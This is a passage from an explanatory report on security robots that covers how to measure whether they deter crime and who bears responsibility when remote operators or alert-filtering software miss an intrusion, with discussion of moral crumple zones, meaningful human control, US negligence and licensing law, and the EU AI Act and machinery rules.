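Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that a robot's visible cameras can deter crime in some cases, but that it is unclear whether robots prevent or solve crimes better than people. He calls them "a form of security theater". A robot could still deter thieves who merely believe it is effective. In one video from an Atlanta complex, two teenagers looking into cars ran off when they were told over a robot's loudspeaker to move away, though they may have gone on to another car park.

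People can also get used to a robot. In Tempe, Arizona, Adam Pioth posted a popular video of a Daxbot that had ordered an onlooker to leave. He visited often and told Proof News that the robots later stopped shouting at him and would only "stop, look at me, and then just keep going really slow". A trial of a few weeks could therefore measure a novelty effect that later wears off.

The Caltrans trial kept much better records than any of these deployments, but it covered one yard and had no comparison site.

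### A study that could measure the effect

A client with many similar sites could measure the robots' effect by choosing at random which sites get them first. One of Knightscope's clients, a casino and entertainment company, has an agreement that allows for robots and other Knightscope equipment at 43 properties, and ten had received robots by September 2024. If the company had chosen the order at random, the properties still waiting would have formed a fair comparison group. This design adds little burden, because every site can still get a robot eventually.

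The number of sites needed depends on how common incidents are. Suppose that each site has an average of *a* incidents a year without a robot and *b* with one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-year trial, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)² sites

| Incidents per site per year without a robot | With a robot | Sites needed in each group |
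|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 236 |

The last row describes sites that have one incident every five years. Even if robots halved crime at such sites, a study would need 472 sites to show it reliably, so one quiet campus can't show whether robots reduce crime. The formula assumes that incidents are independent and that sites within each group have the same underlying rate. Real sites differ and thieves sometimes return, so the number of sites needed would be higher.

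The researchers would have to count incidents from police reports, insurance claims and stock checks, not from the robots' alerts, because a robot that notices damage nobody would otherwise have reported could make crime appear to rise. The researchers would also have to count incidents on neighbouring streets, in case thieves moved there. A site that gave up its robot halfway through should still be analysed as part of the robot group. Otherwise a failure like San Antonio's would be left out of the results.

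A third group of sites could spend the same money on an alternative such as fixed cameras with loudspeakers and a live operator. This would test whether the moving robot adds anything, which the Columbia Crest case does not show. Some clients would need a different comparison. Asylon's largest customer, for example, can staff only about 75% of the guard hours it needs, according to McLaughlin, so its alternative to a robot may be no guard.

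Staged intrusions could measure misses at the same sites. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has run similar tests on human guards. Its investigators tried to carry a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife into federal buildings, and contract guards detected the items in 14 of 27 tests. With so few tests, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. Searching bags is a different job from patrolling a yard, but the result is a reason to test guards and robots under the same conditions instead of assuming that a guard would have caught what a robot missed.

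## Who is answerable when something goes wrong?

A single alert can involve as many as seven parties: the robot's maker, the supplier of its software, the monitoring firm, the operator, the client, the guard firm and the police. One company may fill several of these roles. If a burglar comes through the propped side door at 2 a.m. and attacks a cleaner, who should answer for it depends on who knew about the danger, who could have acted and who had promised to act.

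| Failure | Who knew | Who could have acted | Who had promised to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software discards a real alert | Nobody that night, though the supplier could have measured how often this happens | Whoever set the filter's threshold | The monitoring firm, if its contract says that a person reviews every alert |
| The operator takes the burglar for an employee | The operator saw the person, and the client knew that nobody was due in | The operator, or the client by sending a list of expected visitors | The monitoring firm, through the post orders |
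| The client doesn't answer the operator's call | The operator | The client, or the operator by calling the police directly | The client's named contact, and the monitoring firm if the post orders give it a next step |

When the client doesn't answer the phone, much depends on the wording of the post orders. If they say only to "notify the facility manager", the operator is left unsure what to do next. Adding an instruction to call the police if nobody answers within three minutes makes clear who has to act. The guard firm and the police become answerable only once somebody has called them.

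### Blame for the person at the screen

In practice, blame often falls on the person closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and within two weeks a Los Angeles Times headline blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filter that started the accident.

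The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, were in a position closer to a security operator's, because the automation handed over control in the middle of an emergency. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The confused pilots had 4 minutes 20 seconds before the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on that plane. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A robot company could similarly argue that its robot sent the alert, so whatever happened next was the operator's fault.

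After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charging the safety driver. Federal investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

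An operator who has only a few seconds and one camera view to judge an alert is easy to blame when that judgement is wrong. If the operator dismisses an alert about a man who turns out to be a burglar, investigators can replay the video as often as they like, already knowing what he was. The record shows which button the operator pressed, but it may not show that the software had labelled the man an employee or that five other alerts were waiting.

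Blame doesn't always fall on the operator, however. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians' screens indicated that no dose had been delivered, and months of inquiry had put the fault with the manufacturer by the time the press reported the accidents. A burglary that the software failed to show the operator resembles the Therac-25 case, while one that the operator saw and misjudged is more like Flight 447.

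Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Her concept also doesn't excuse carelessness. An operator who ignores clear video of someone breaking a lock is at fault, even if the software is poor.

### What it takes to be in control

If an operator can be blamed without having had much control, it helps to know how much control would make the blame fair. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for meaningful control, developed for autonomous weapons but also applied to self-driving cars. It starts from the premise that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little.

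The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the human reasons for using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. Security software that treated everyone in a corridor at 2 a.m. as an intruder would have the same flaw, and would appear accurate as long as nobody worked late. The robot in the US Army test that seemed to ignore people below a certain height also failed the tracking condition.

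The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If no one person understands both, a responsibility gap can open. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but consider the commander responsible, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The same gap could open in a control centre if an engineer knows that the filter discards 5% of real alerts but doesn't feel answerable for any burglary, while the team leader on duty feels answerable but has never seen the figure.

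An operator with seconds to decide can't investigate the software during an alert. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar problem with pilots and automatic collision avoidance. Pilots have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do their job, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. A pilot who fails to check is responsible because of that earlier failure, unless the designers made checking impossible, in which case they are responsible. A security operator's control would likewise have to come largely from preparation. A few more seconds of video would add little unless the operator already knew how often the software is wrong in poor light and had the authority to send a guard when unsure.

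On this account, the person in control can be someone other than the operator at the screen. A manager who decides which alerts the software may close could meet the tracing condition for all of those alerts, even while off duty, but only if they know how many real events the software closes by mistake.

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons the system should follow. The client wants to catch burglars, the monitoring firm wants a manageable number of alerts, and an employee who works late wants to be left alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) aims to resolve an ambiguity in the concept so that designers can apply it more easily.

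### When a human check makes a poor system acceptable

Adding a human overseer can also make things worse, by persuading buyers to accept software they would otherwise reject. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government software. He concludes from research on such software that people can't reliably oversee it as these policies expect. They defer to wrong advice, and when they overrule the software they often make the decision worse. Training reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. The policies therefore give false reassurance and shift blame from the leaders and suppliers who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

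Green's clearest example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by the police's facial recognition system. The police chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers' investigation, and the chief said that facial recognition had not failed. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the suppliers bore more of the responsibility than the detective, because they had chosen to use the system.

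Suppliers can also promote the software as better than people, then point to the human check whenever someone doubts it. Cobalt Robotics, which supplies security robots, shows signs of this when it tells clients that its robots never tire and that its specialists raise "the level of human judgment". Such a company could praise the robot's vigilance after a success and blame the specialist's judgement after a failure.

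Green's argument applies only partly to security operators. He notes that much of his analysis extends beyond government, but a lot of his evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. An operator can often see whether a shape is a person or a shadow. In Baltimore County, the school system's reviewers cancelled the false gun alert within about two minutes, so their part of the oversight worked. Green's criticism is stronger when the operator can't tell from the picture what is true, for example when an operator with one view has to decide whether a stranger is allowed in the building.

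He proposes that before using a system, an agency justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit that justification for public review and approval. A city council voting on a robot lease could follow this procedure in full. A private client has no public to consult, but it can refuse to sign until the company shows how often its operators catch staged intruders, including some the software has labelled as employees.

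### One contract and one name

In its 2026 material, Knightscope addresses divided responsibility by promising "One Contract. One Accountable Entity" for the robots, the software, the remote team and the guards. It describes itself as "answerable for the outcome, not the invoice". It calls the remote team leader who decides whether to escalate an event "the accountable human in the loop" and "the named individual on the receipt".

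With separate suppliers, a client whose alert didn't reach the right person might have to prove whether the robot, the software or the monitoring firm was at fault before anyone paid. Under a single contract, the client could leave Knightscope to work that out internally. Knightscope would also have a reason to fix weak hand-offs, since it couldn't pass the cost of a failure to another firm.

But the contract can't cover the police or a client that fails to answer the phone, and a cleaner injured in the building has no contract with Knightscope. Having only one accountable entity becomes a weakness if Knightscope can't pay a large claim, so the client should check Knightscope's insurance.

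Naming the team leader is also a limited safeguard, because the leader sees only what the software and the analysts have passed on. Managers elsewhere probably decide how strict the filter is and how many analysts work each night. The leader may have real authority over an escalation, but a record naming only the leader would create the conditions for Elish's moral crumple zone. Knightscope could avoid this by also recording who approved the filter settings and the staffing level.

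The contract may also limit the responsibility that a company advertises. Alarm-monitoring contracts in the United States commonly limit what the company must pay, sometimes to a fixed sum or a few months' fees, however large the loss. A client should check any robot contract for such a limit and ask whether it covers missed alerts, operators' errors and the acts of subcontractors. If a company that calls itself "answerable for the outcome" is liable for only $1,000 of a $200,000 theft, the client bears nearly all the risk.

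Courts don't enforce these limits in every case. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a monitoring company received fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper but didn't pass them to the fire department. New York's highest court held that the company's contract could protect it from claims of ordinary negligence but not of gross negligence, meaning reckless indifference to others' rights. Other states draw the line differently. An operator's honest mistake about a stranger would probably be ordinary negligence at most. A company that knew its software was discarding real alerts and did nothing would be less likely to be protected by its contract.

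### Negligence and licences in the United States

A person suing for negligence in the United States has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. A client can use its contract to show what the monitoring firm agreed to do. The injured cleaner needs another basis for a duty of care, and Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that many American courts follow, provides three. A firm that takes on a protective service can be liable for physical harm if its carelessness increased the danger, if it had taken over a duty the client owed to the victim, or if the client or the victim relied on it. The cleaner's case would be stronger if, for example, her employer had dismissed the night guard because the robot was coming.

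Causation may be harder to prove. In the earlier five-minute burglary example, no guard arrived in time even when the operator made no mistake. A monitoring firm could argue that the right decision would not have changed the outcome, and the guards' slow response would then protect the firm from liability for its operator's error. The building's owner may have its own duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable crime, and hiring a robot company doesn't necessarily discharge it. Police are hard to sue for failing to come, because American courts generally hold that they owe protection to the public as a whole and not to a particular victim.

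States also decide who needs a security licence, and their laws don't always fit remote work. In California, section 7582.1 of the Business and Professions Code covers companies that provide guards or patrols, and describes a guard as someone who works on or near the protected premises. Someone who questions strangers in an office lobby would normally need to register as a guard, but an operator who does this through a robot from a desk in Utah may fall outside the definition. California separately licenses companies that monitor alarm systems, but a patrol robot isn't obviously one. Clients should ask the company which licence it holds, whether its operators need their own, and whether the state regulator agrees.

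A licence is useful mainly because it lets a regulator check people's backgrounds and remove those who misbehave. It is weak evidence of how well someone interprets a robot's video.

### Operators in another country

Licensing and lawsuits are more complicated when the operator is abroad. The robot dog at 445 Cleveland, the Atlanta apartment complex watched from Bogotá, runs on software from Undaunted. The complex's owner, Avi Wolf, calls the person in Colombia "our operator", but FOX 5 Atlanta does not report who employs the operator, what background checks they passed or whether they hold a licence. Those details matter to a tenant who wants to complain about what the operator did.

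A tenant injured after an operator's mistake would usually sue a company, not the operator, so the claim would be simpler if the operator's employer were American. If the employer is a Colombian contractor with no property in the United States, a judgment against it could be hard to collect. An American court also can't compel a witness in Bogotá to testify as easily as one in Atlanta. A client can avoid some of these problems by requiring its American supplier to accept liability for everything its foreign operators do.

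In its undated client guide, Cobalt Robotics says that its specialists, all based in the United States, pass a background check that includes county criminal records for the past seven years, national and international criminal records, sex-offender registers and a global watchlist. These checks address a real risk, because a dishonest operator could tell a thief which offices are empty and where the robot is, even if the robots themselves "cannot be an insider threat", as Cobalt claims.

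The case for using operators in the client's own country is that regulators, courts and employers can reach them more easily after a failure. A clean record or a US location does not show that an operator can tell a burglar from an employee. An operator in Bogotá with good post orders and few robots to watch may do that better than an overloaded one in Utah.

### What the EU requires, and when

European law regulates a robot as a machine separately from the AI inside it. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) makes the manufacturer responsible for the machine's safe design. A company that has a machine made and sells it under its own name counts as the manufacturer, so a firm that rebrands another company's robot may take on that responsibility. The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for the police, but it probably still covers an ordinary commercial robot that the police buy.

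Annex III of the same law, which is due to apply from January 2027, sets out rules for autonomous mobile machinery. If a machine needs a supervisory function, that function must let a person monitor the machine remotely and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must get a full and accurate view of the machine's movements, as well as warnings of danger. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. A single narrow camera view would be unlikely to meet the requirement for a full view, and a robot that kept patrolling after losing its connection could break the rule against operating without active supervision. But these provisions exist to stop the machine from hurting people, so a robot could comply with all of them and still fail to detect intruders.

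The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out more detailed requirements for the quality of oversight, though its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If an operator of such a system has only seconds to respond, one camera view and no authority to send a guard, the supplier would be at fault under Article 14 and the employer under Article 26.

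A security robot that only reports open doors and unknown people is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III generally classes a robot as high-risk if it identifies people from a distance by their faces, which could include one that compares everyone it meets with stored pictures of authorised staff. In most such cases, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, which a control centre with one operator on duty could not do. An employer could also make the system high-risk by using a robot's records to evaluate how its staff behave. Annex III also covers software that sets priorities for sending out emergency services, so a robot company whose software ranked calls for the police would need legal advice.

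These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the new timetable.

| Date | What applies | Possible effect on security robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties | A robot whose AI talks to people may have to make clear that they are not speaking to a person |
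| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems listed in Annex III, including Articles 14 and 26 | Robots that identify people by their faces |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements added to the machinery rules | Software that keeps a robot from hitting people |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Some police and municipal robots |

Machinery has its own row because the Omnibus changed how the AI Act and the machinery rules fit together. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to products in Section A of its Annex I from August 2028. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, machinery has moved from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping rules. The European Commission will therefore write the AI requirements for machines into the machinery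 rules themselves.

The delay gives companies more than a year to sell face-recognising robots in the EU without meeting Articles 14 and 26, though data protection law already restricts such robots. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, private companies can also generally keep using high-risk systems sold before the duties begin, as long as nobody significantly changes the design. A client that wants trained operators with real authority before December 2027 has to require them in its contract.

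### Who holds the recordings

Any claim about a missed alert or a wrong decision depends on evidence, which is often held by the company that made the mistake. Cobalt's clients can see their robots' activity on a dashboard and request video. Cobalt stores the recordings on its servers and, to protect clients' privacy, doesn't let its specialists download them. The injured cleaner has no access to the dashboard. In the United States, she would probably need a lawyer to demand the video while it is still in Cobalt's 30-day record. In the EU, people can generally ask for a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which may include video.

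For high-risk systems, Article 26 will require users to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. These logs record what the system did but need not include video, so a client could still have a complete log of an alert after the video is gone.

Knightscope promises an exportable log, but the log depends on Signals, the company's unfinished platform, so a client signing today should ask what can already be exported. For anyone to judge an operator fairly, the log would need to include the picture as it appeared on the operator's screen, the label the software had given it and the number of other alerts waiting. Almost any mistake would look inexcusable if the log contained only the robot's full recording and the operator's decision.

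The New York police's rules for their own robots almost reverse the private arrangement. NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* policy, dated 4 February 2026, covers three models, including a version of Spot called Digidog. A trained operator has to stay at the scene and control the robot continuously. The policy bans using the robots for routine patrols, surveillance, crowd control or facial recognition. When a unit needs specialist help, a supervisor in one of two specialist units decides whether a robot is appropriate. Staff log the date, place and purpose of each deployment, along with the names of the operator and the person who authorised it. Misuse can lead to disciplinary or criminal penalties.

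It is much easier to find out who was in charge under these rules than under a private contract that outsiders can't read. The rules also put the person who authorised the deployment on record, along with the operator. But they suit a short emergency, and would rule out most of what commercial security robots do because they would not let one operator look after several sites.

The NYPD also keeps none of the video or sound from these robots. This protects bystanders' privacy but removes the best evidence of what the operator could see, and a public request under the state's freedom of information law can't produce it. The police can name everyone involved in an incident, but they have no robot footage to show whether those people acted reasonably. A private company may have the whole event on video but refuse to release it without a court order.
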